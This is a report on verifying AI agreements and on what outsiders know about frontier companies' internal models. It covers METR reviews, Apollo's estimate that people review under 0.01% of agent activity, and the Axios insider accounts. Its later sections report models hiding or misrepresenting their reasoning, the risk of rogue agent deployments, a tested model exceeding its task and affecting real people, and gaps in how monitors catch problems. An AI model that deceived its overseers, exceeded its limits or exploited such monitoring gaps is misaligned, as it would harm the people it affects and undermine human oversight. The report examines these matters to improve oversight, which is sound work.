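Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 50, *k* is 1 and λ is 0.1. The right side is then 4, and the watcher must detect at least a third of failed attempts. If the weapon is worth 100 instead of 50, the right side rises to 9 and the watcher must detect about 89% of them. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the *transparency requirement*.

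The *security requirement* sets a maximum on how much inspections can reveal. If they reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better by attacking than by keeping the deal, the inspected state won't allow them. When this maximum is below the minimum needed to deter cheating, no level of inspection will work. If inspections revealed only whether the inspected state was complying, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could open up until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

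#### A treaty that worked

In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers, which could move at night and escape detection by satellite, so each side needed inspectors on the other's territory. The Americans first proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. The CIA recommended no inspections.

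Negotiators solved this in the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, by limiting what inspectors could learn. One Soviet factory made a permitted missile that looked much like a banned one. American engineers designed a sensor for the factory's exit that would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the permitted missile's design. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, decided that their generals were resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

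Good inspections didn't make the treaty last. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that the two countries later abandoned it, and that in 2023 Russia also suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, the treaty that limited their long-range nuclear weapons.

#### Inspections that failed

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors tried to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them when sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, most often at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes, but Saddam also lived in the palaces and the office guarded him. The United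 States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams.

Senior American officials, like the suspicious buyers in Milgrom's model, took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had something to hide. This reasoning failed because Iraq had another motive for secrecy, and the United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons that didn't exist. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened if inspections had posed no danger to the regime. That is hard to know, since the United States had spent years trying to overthrow Saddam and might have found other reasons to invade.

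The paper's broader evidence shows that this trade-off is common, but not how often it was decisive. The three settings it examines account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off need not have caused all of that spending.

A regulator could easily make the same mistake about an AI company that keeps reviewers out. The company might be hiding a dangerous model, or it might be protecting its training methods from a reviewer who also works with its competitors. The INF Treaty negotiators dealt with this problem by narrowing the question inspectors had to answer and building an instrument that collected only the information needed to answer it.

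### What one state can check about another's AI

States tend to limit the arms they can count. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited large warships without any inspectors, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could keep count. The same governments failed to limit aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited missile launchers because satellites could see them, although the missiles themselves were what mattered.

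For AI, they can count some things and not others.

| What an agreement might limit | What a rival can observe from outside | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced chips | Sales by the few companies that make them | Smuggled chips and old stock |
| Data centres and electricity | Large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | Small sites, and what the computers are doing |
| Training runs | Little beyond a site's probable computing power | The size and purpose of a run |
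| Algorithms | Published research | Everything unpublished |
| Internal use of models | Almost nothing | Whether a model is helping to build its successor |

The first two rows are most like battleships. The last three need cooperation, and the final one is especially difficult because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its models are being used to answer customers or do research.

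*Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement between the United States and China, would track 98.5% of AI chips through audited sites, according to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). The verification technology is meant to work without either side trusting the other, and would take another one to two years to develop. The proposal also assumes that states have about ten years before someone can build enough untrackable computing power.

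A 2025 study led by Mauricio Baker identified six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as protecting whistleblowers. Its conclusion was similarly cautious: together these methods could eventually be enough, but engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies. So states can already find most large data centres, but it will be some time before they can reliably check the work done inside them.

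This is a problem for proposals that restrict research as well as computing power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research until people know how to develop superintelligence safely. They make verification a key part of the agreement because the parties don't trust each other. The limit on training resembles the limits on warships, but to check a ban on research, inspectors would need to know what a country's scientists are working on, which may reveal much more than whether the country is complying.

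### Plan A: letting everyone see the research

In a classified memorandum of July 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr argued that continued secrecy about the bomb was a mistake and that the danger it posed called for openness between countries. He put his case to Roosevelt and Churchill but persuaded neither.

Plan A applies a similar idea to AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the plan relies on a joint agreement because American officials fear that if the United States slowed down alone, China would continue and gain a dangerous advantage. Companies would scale up AI rapidly in the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s at models about as capable as human geniuses to research how to keep AI under control.

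The United States and China would decide what to ban by looking at each other's work, which the plan calls *total research transparency*. Companies would train models and run experiments in special data centres that both countries monitor. Anyone could see nearly everything a company's own researchers can see, including code and experimental results, and could pay to run experiments there. Nobody, including the researchers, could view the model weights.

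To protect the weights, the plan would cap the information leaving each research site at about one megabyte a second and publish a record of it. At that speed, a thief using the whole connection would need 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model. The cap would only slow a theft, so the plan relies on the public record and other security measures to catch it.

#### Cotra's case for it

Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, supports the idea from her recent experience helping to run a review of AI companies for METR. METR had to justify each question in advance by showing that it bore on the risk of losing control of AI. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, but it could not simply ask a company to describe its training in detail, so it had little chance of finding problems that nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff checked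 the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. When more people could discuss them, they raised many new considerations.

Under total transparency, outsiders wouldn't need to know beforehand what to look for. Cotra also thinks rules would be easier to enforce. Regulators wouldn't have to define every borderline case in advance, because competitors' researchers, who have the expertise and a motive, could immediately point out when a company violated the spirit of a rule. A company would also find it much harder to train hidden loyalties into systems that governments and armies depend on.

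The plan would also change what companies gain from a discovery. A company that finds a faster but less controllable kind of AI now has a reason to pursue it before someone else does. If every competitor saw the method at once, the company would gain no lead and have less reason to take the risk. Transparency would also remove the lag that makes secret racing attractive in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

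Cotra admits that this would be very hard to achieve. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She thinks the likely outcome is a more limited system that relies on outside auditors.

### Leaks, theft and refusal

Publishing training methods would help anyone with a hidden data centre. If 1.5% of chips escape tracking and published methods make training ten times as efficient, the hidden chips could do what 15% of all chips could have done before. Plan A's main answer is to slow the discovery of new methods, so that there is less to leak.

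Its designers also argue that secrecy would protect less than people hope. They guess that about 67% of progress in methods would leak under total transparency, and 47% if researchers worked inside a secure area but could still go home. They think cutting leakage to about 14% would require stopping researchers from leaving or communicating with anyone outside. These are rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts. But if the first two are even roughly right, ordinary security would stop only another fifth of the progress from leaking, while the public would lose most of its ability to check the work. The designers accept the extra leakage because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects.

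Theft of weights would be more serious, because a country that cheated on the agreement could combine them with published methods and untracked chips. The plan therefore needs security that can withstand the best foreign intelligence services. Los Alamos is a discouraging precedent, because Fuchs had authorised access to the secrets he passed on. Plan A's rule that even researchers cannot see the weights would at least deny an insider like him the easiest way to steal them.

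Total transparency might also discourage companies from running useful tests that could show their models misbehaving, because they would have to publish the results. Ding sees the same problem in compulsory reporting. The plan would also help slower companies and countries catch up, so if the agreement collapsed, competitors would be left in the kind of close race that is most dangerous in Armstrong's model.

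The two governments may also refuse. Chatham House, a British international affairs institute, argues that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. It adds that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty, since it can regulate the industry at home. Plan A partly avoids the Chinese objection because no foreign inspector would see the weights, but it would open the training processes almost completely.

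In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Plan A easily meets the transparency requirement but may fail the security requirement. If AI methods decide which country is militarily stronger, showing them to a rival could be as dangerous as showing it the weak points of an air base. The leading country would accept this only if it feared uncontrolled AI more than losing its lead. A device that reported only whether a data centre was complying would expose much less, as the sensor at the Soviet missile factory did, but it would leave the public and outside scientists as uninformed as before.

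States that refuse inspections can later accept them. The Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory for decades before accepting them in 1987, after the inspectors' task became narrower and Soviet leaders reconsidered the danger. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that states can agree on arms control even when relations are tense. Chatham House thinks that lasting rules on AI may emerge after a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating. Verification technology that takes a year or two to develop would then come too late unless someone had already started on it.

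### Trading knowledge for restraint

Countries could also share knowledge selectively. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a bargain in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they do not divert it to weapons.

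The leader could offer money instead of sharing discoveries, but it might stop paying once the follower had fallen too far behind to compete. Sharing discoveries keeps the follower able to resume the race. This threat gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the bargain, and neither country needs to monitor the other perfectly.

When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too large nor too small. A follower that is almost level may prefer to try to win, and one that is far behind has little to threaten the leader with. The two countries therefore need some idea of how far apart they are, and secrecy makes that harder to judge.

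AI makes such a bargain difficult because the same general methods improve many kinds of system. A leader could share a new drug or battery design without helping its rival build a more powerful model, but sharing the AI techniques that produced them might give the rival that help. Methods for keeping AI under control would be better to trade, though some also make models more useful and therefore more competitive.

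The Soviet Union obtained American bomb designs without promising anything in return. A leader that expects to lose some of its secrets anyway has a reason to trade them early, while it can still get restraint from rivals in exchange.

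## What is known about models kept inside companies

Nobody can tell from outside a data centre what its models are doing, so most of what the public knows about internal use comes from one long outside investigation at Anthropic, figures that Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish, and insiders who talked to a reporter.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free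 use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, its own analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). But METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), so it depended heavily on the company's own measurements.

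METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear right answer, such as making a program pass a set of tests. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without saying that the finding was about well-specified tasks. Nobody knows how far the result applies to messier work.

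### How the capability index works

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, which is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Single benchmarks wear out, because early models score near zero on a hard test and later models score near 100%. Epoch AI's index therefore puts many benchmarks on one scale. It gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and picks the values that best fit all the known scores under the formula

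expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* × (*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 0.1, a model whose capability is 5 points above the difficulty should score 62%, and one 20 points above it should score 88%. Two models can be compared even if they were run on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models were run on both. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so only differences and rates of growth are meaningful.

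Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This would mean that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

Adding the unreleased models raised this estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With only the public models, one could argue that capability jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and otherwise grew at its old pace. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule this out. But *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post that redraws METR's chart, shows that a milder version, with a jump at Mythos and then growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data quite well.

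Other reasonable choices of data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish than its size. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain it. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

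Well-informed outsiders had underestimated the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial one, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic already had the data that changed METR's view.

### A gap of about five points

Brinton used METR's chart to calculate the *internal-public gap*, the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and its best public one. The chart places each internal snapshot at the date when most Anthropic employees could use it. Anthropic's daily gap averaged about 5 points from late February to late September 2026.

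Suppose, for example, that for 60 days employees have a model that scores 160. The best public model scores 152 for the first 40 days and 159 for the last 20. The gap is 8 points for 40 days and 1 point for 20, an average of 5.7 points. A gap calculated this way depends as much on how long the company waits to release a model as on how much better each new model is.

Brinton's result doesn't change much with the details. It rises to 5.4 if he allows for a period when Anthropic rolled back its public model Fable, and another variant gives 4.5.

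dprkay puts METR's recent trend at 29 points a year, so a 5-point gap equals about nine weeks of progress. At the earlier rate of roughly 15 points a year, the same gap would equal about four months.

dprkay found much smaller gaps, of 1.6 to 1.7 points or about three weeks, for two internal snapshots that share their dates with public models. He takes these to be different versions of the same underlying model. They are compatible with Brinton's figure, because his average also includes the weeks when employees had a new model and the public still had the old one.

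The company's lead is probably larger than five points. A small research team may use a model well before most employees can, and the chart includes the model only from the later date. A company can also run its models with far more computing power than its customers can afford. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, loosely put the difference at 10,000 times, so two groups with the same model could get very different results.

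The gap also describes only Anthropic, because the chart behind Brinton's calculation shows no other company's models. METR had used the most capable internal models at Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as Anthropic's, for a risk report earlier in the year, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

### What Anthropic removed

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR freely shared its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

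METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kinds of evidence are missing. Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was among the redactions. Readers can therefore check the argument from the capability index but have to trust METR about much of the rest. Trusting METR is harder because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have helped if they could have seen it.

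METR had also planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but this check was dropped from the project's scope midway, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). A company can say that safety is a priority and can label almost any project as safety work, but outsiders cannot see where the computing power went without access to the company's records.

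Anthropic's August risk report shows how a redaction can change what readers conclude. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but readers could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

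The difference affects when the company's own safety rules apply. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of AI dramatically accelerating its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low but said those models had plausibly already crossed that threshold. Anthropic thought it might soon meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration.

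The evidence has improved since the start of the year. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the report, including METR's own tests. Without that evidence, it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion.

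### The companies' own figures

Anthropic has published some measurements of how it uses its models, which Pistillo and colleagues collect. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic also rates its research work on a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works with full autonomy. Two of the levels matter most here:

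- At level 3, "AI collaborates", agents do large chunks of a task under close direction, while people still make the decisions and fit the pieces together.
- At level 4, "AI leads", agents do most of a task from start to finish after a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve.

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

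Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so an error in how they judge a task could affect the whole series. The average would also be about the same whether AI led 26% of tasks in every project or led every task in a quarter of the projects and almost none in the others. In the first case, people would still be involved in every project. In the second, a quarter of the company's research would already be running with people only supervising. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report each kind of task separately and to flag any line of research that AI leads throughout.

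As of November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of a human researcher. This figure doesn't show how much of the agents' work was useful. OpenAI also reports how often its agents succeed at each kind of research task but, unlike Anthropic, it doesn't publish levels of automation.

One large project can distort a measure of effort. To solve the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, and they produced 130 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to get through the output.

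None of these numbers directly measures how much AI progress has sped up. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Anthropic put the average productivity gain to its staff from Mythos Preview at fourfold, while METR later estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast. Both could be right, since researchers who write code four times as quickly may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Readers also can't tell from the published figures whether Anthropic or OpenAI has automated more of its research, because the two companies count different things.

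### How Apollo gets to "under 0.01%"

Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and sabotage. They use "Handoff" for the process in which companies delegate AI research to agents, first doing the work, then checking it, and finally making the decisions. They claim, based on scattered company statements, that people review less than 0.01% of what the agents do.

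For Anthropic, the steps are:

1. An automated monitor flags about one or two transcripts in every thousand. A transcript is the record of one agent's session.
2. The monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. The total must therefore be between 50 million (if it flags two in a thousand) and 100 million (if it flags one).
3. People review about 50 transcripts a week, which is between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of the total.

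They infer from OpenAI's reporting in March that the company's monitors escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of coding sessions for human review. They use 0.01% as an upper bound for both companies, which is at least a hundred times the share they calculated for Anthropic.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on several assumptions. Anthropic's numbers come from two publications, and Pistillo and colleagues assume that both describe the same monitor in a typical week. Anthropic's numbers cover only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI's cover only coding. The result applies to all agent activity only if people don't review much more of it outside these settings, and to the whole industry only if these two companies are typical.

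"Review" here also means only dedicated safety review, in which someone examines a record for signs of misbehaviour. An engineer who reads an agent's code before using it, or redirects an agent halfway through a task, does not count. The summary mentions people reviewing agent activity without explaining this narrow definition, which makes human involvement sound rarer than the calculation shows.

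Reading a tiny share of 50 million transcripts can be enough if the monitor picks out the right ones. It is more worrying that people look at only about one in every 2,000 transcripts that the monitor flags. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags before a person sees any of them, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it didn't test the summarising and human review steps extensively. Automated monitors can miss things, and may share blind spots with the agents they watch. The important unknown is how many serious problems both the monitors and the human reviewers miss, and the 0.01% figure doesn't measure that.

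### What public documentation covers

The companies' regular documentation adds little about internal use. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Both the questions and the set of companies changed between editions, so the fall doesn't prove that the same companies' disclosure dropped by 18 points.

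The index mainly covers a company's flagship product, so a developer could earn a high score by thoroughly documenting the model it sells while revealing little about a stronger one that only its staff can use. Pistillo and colleagues similarly criticise the reports that companies publish with each new model for describing only that model and leaving out how the company organises its research and how much of that research agents now do.

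### What employees told Axios

Some of what is known about internal models comes from insiders' accounts rather than measurements. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that the companies' most powerful internal models can be released safely. They said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

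Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and added that the company had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work.

Two dozen sources is a lot for such a story, but readers can't tell how representative they are. The sources are anonymous, so nobody outside Axios knows how many work at each company, how senior they are, or whether they have used the models themselves. Someone "familiar with" a debate may not have taken part in it, and "many" could mean thirty people or a thousand. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Anonymity protects employees who could lose their jobs for speaking openly, but it leaves the public unable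 to weigh one account against another.

Some of the story can be checked against other evidence. Unreleased models are clearly very capable. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Senior staff have also given similar warnings under their own names. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

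The sources describe internal models as far more powerful than public ones, which is harder to reconcile with a gap of about nine weeks. However, Brinton's data stop in late September, and the companies may have built much stronger models since. An index of ordinary benchmarks may also not measure the abilities that let a model solve a famous problem. Settling this would require newer scores from inside the companies.

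According to Mills, some people inside and outside the companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only and giving customers access through narrower products in areas such as science and business. That would make the gap between internal and public models permanent. Brinton and Patel propose the opposite, which is to make companies release a model before using it to build the next one.

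### What companies could disclose

If the strongest models do stay inside, outsiders will depend even more on what companies disclose about them. Charnock and colleagues list what developers should reveal, in four categories:

- *Capabilities*: how an internal model is related to the public ones, how it scores on a few benchmarks relevant to AI research, where it is far ahead of them, and what share of the company's internal use goes to it.
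- *Usage*: which tasks it does, whether it usually works unsupervised for minutes or for days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- *Safety mitigations*: which safeguards are in place, how the company has tried to defeat them, and how the model scores on tests for misaligned behaviour.
- *Governance*: which uses the company forbids, who has access, how staff report incidents, and what the company plans to do if it sees worrying behaviour.

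One definition of an internal model covers any model that does privileged work, such as generating training data or running safety tests, even if the public can use the same model. The more common definition covers only models that a company keeps entirely to itself. Under that definition, a developer could release a model and then stop reporting on what it does inside the company.

Charnock and colleagues accept that if a company reveals a big shift of computing power towards internal research, its rivals may feel they have to make the same shift. They therefore propose giving summaries to the public and the details, in confidence, to regulators or auditors. To limit the burden on companies, each would report benchmark scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

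Charnock and colleagues have a weaker answer to the concern that disclosure could embarrass companies. A company that admits to letting agents run for days without supervision invites an investigation, and a confidential channel doesn't help, because regulators read the reports. They reply that finding such problems early is in the developer's own interest. This may persuade careful companies, but it is less likely to persuade careless ones, which have the most to hide.

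Companies can already answer most of these questions. Pistillo and colleagues also want them to find out things they may not know, mainly how far people still review the agents' work and make the decisions.

| What outsiders need to know | What companies would report |
| --- | --- |
| Whether anyone catches serious problems | The share of deliberately planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, that get past both AI monitors and people |
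| Whether people act in time | The time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a fix |
| Whether agents choose the research | The level of automation for each kind of task, and the computing power that agents can use without asking |
| Whether people still make the big decisions | A list of decisions reserved for people, the share of planted bad proposals that people reject, and every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway |

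The US Transportation Security Administration already tests airport screeners with planted flaws, projecting images of fictitious weapons onto live X-ray screens to measure how often they spot the weapons. Apollo has run similar tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors, but nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers at the next stage.

Response times can reveal problems that detection rates don't. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Delays could grow quickly in a crisis. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. A company would surely add reviewers, but Pistillo and colleagues doubt that it could always add enough. They suggest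 that if review times suddenly lengthen, governments should treat this as a warning that they may need to step in.

The planted proposals address a separate problem, that a person can approve a decision without really making it. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people's AI agents were secretly told to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. A company could therefore truthfully report that a human authorised every large training run, even if that person had approved whatever the agents suggested.

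Pistillo and colleagues want an American government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to turn these measures into a reporting standard, and they want independent assessors to check the results. The assessors would need some control over when and where the flaws were planted. Reviewers who suspect a test are likely to be more alert, so a company that warned them, or ran the test in the same week every year, would get a better score than it would if the test measured its everyday review.

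## What outside reviewers could and could not establish

Anthropic publishes assessments of how dangerous its own models are, and METR reviewed two sections of the August 2026 assessment. The first covered AI speeding up the company's research, and the second covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning the danger that a model with unintended aims uses its access to do serious harm.

### METR's review of the misalignment section

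Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but did not change its conclusions.

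The section they reviewed, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), builds its case from eight claims. Three of them carry much of the weight:

- The models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities".
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- If such misalignment did exist, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

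The third claim is a weak fallback, so the argument depends heavily on the first two.

METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had claimed. Jurkovic and colleagues based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

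These grounds for agreement are likely to stop holding as models improve. If a model is safe only because it can't do very much, the conclusion holds until the company builds a more capable one. Safety that comes from good aims learned in training might carry over to a stronger model trained in the same way.

A reviewer's agreement is also weak evidence if the reviewer would probably have agreed even if the risk were high. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that a review would find low risk in 90% of cases where the risk is low. If it would also find low risk in 60% of cases where the risk is high, a finding of low risk should lower your estimate only to about 14%. If it would make that mistake in only 10% of high-risk cases, your estimate should fall below 3%. These numbers are invented, but METR's doubts about the methods are a reason to think its agreement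 is closer to the first case.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version would therefore have thought better of the monitoring than the reviewers did, even if every sentence they read was true. Similarly, the public wording of the section on research hid how close the company's private estimate was to a twofold speed-up. Readers learned of both differences because a reviewer had seen the private version and was able to disclose them.

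Anthropic deserves credit for allowing this criticism to be published, but its right of veto limits what the public can learn from a series of reviews. If five of ten reviews were unfavourable and a company blocked four of those, the public would see five favourable reviews and one unfavourable one. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has blocked a review, but readers of the published reviews cannot check.

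### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is a broader assessment that covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examines whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes as it reasons), and shared private information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them.

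METR sorted the evidence as a detective might:

- *Means*: which harmful actions could the agents take?
- *Motive*: might they try?
- *Opportunity*: would an attempt get past the safeguards?

It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down. It expected this robustness to increase substantially within months. Here too, the reassuring part of the conclusion depends on the agents' current limits.

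METR had more editorial freedom than in its earlier work. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the report. Each company could still remove or anonymise its own private information. A company could also leave the project without METR telling anyone, provided it had not yet approved any of that information for publication.

The silent exit raises Dye's problem again, that outsiders can't interpret silence unless they know there is something to disclose. If a fifth company had joined, seen a damaging draft and left, readers of the final report would not have known it had taken part, so they could not have drawn any conclusion from its absence.

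METR disclosed other compromises. It noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR said it designed the process this way partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. A reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR stood by its conclusions, and the omissions may not have changed them, but a customer or regulator deciding which company to worry about would have wanted the comparisons.

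### Testing by a government institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), like METR, depends on developers for access. Developers have let it test models without some of the safeguards on the public versions. This testing shows what a model can do if someone gets past those safeguards.

In one of these tests, in 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had given the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

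AISI published a report on the incident in August, although it reflected badly on its own precautions as well as on the model. It also paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and resumed most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI's willingness to publish its own failure makes its reports of other organisations' failures more believable. The incident also shows that deep access carries risks, because a tester who removes a model's safeguards needs to put other protections in place.

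AISI does not always tell the public which company a result concerns. In December it published results for a model under the code name DERWENT without naming the developer, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Readers could see how the model compared with others, but they couldn't ask the developer what it planned to do about the result.

### What reviewers miss even with full access

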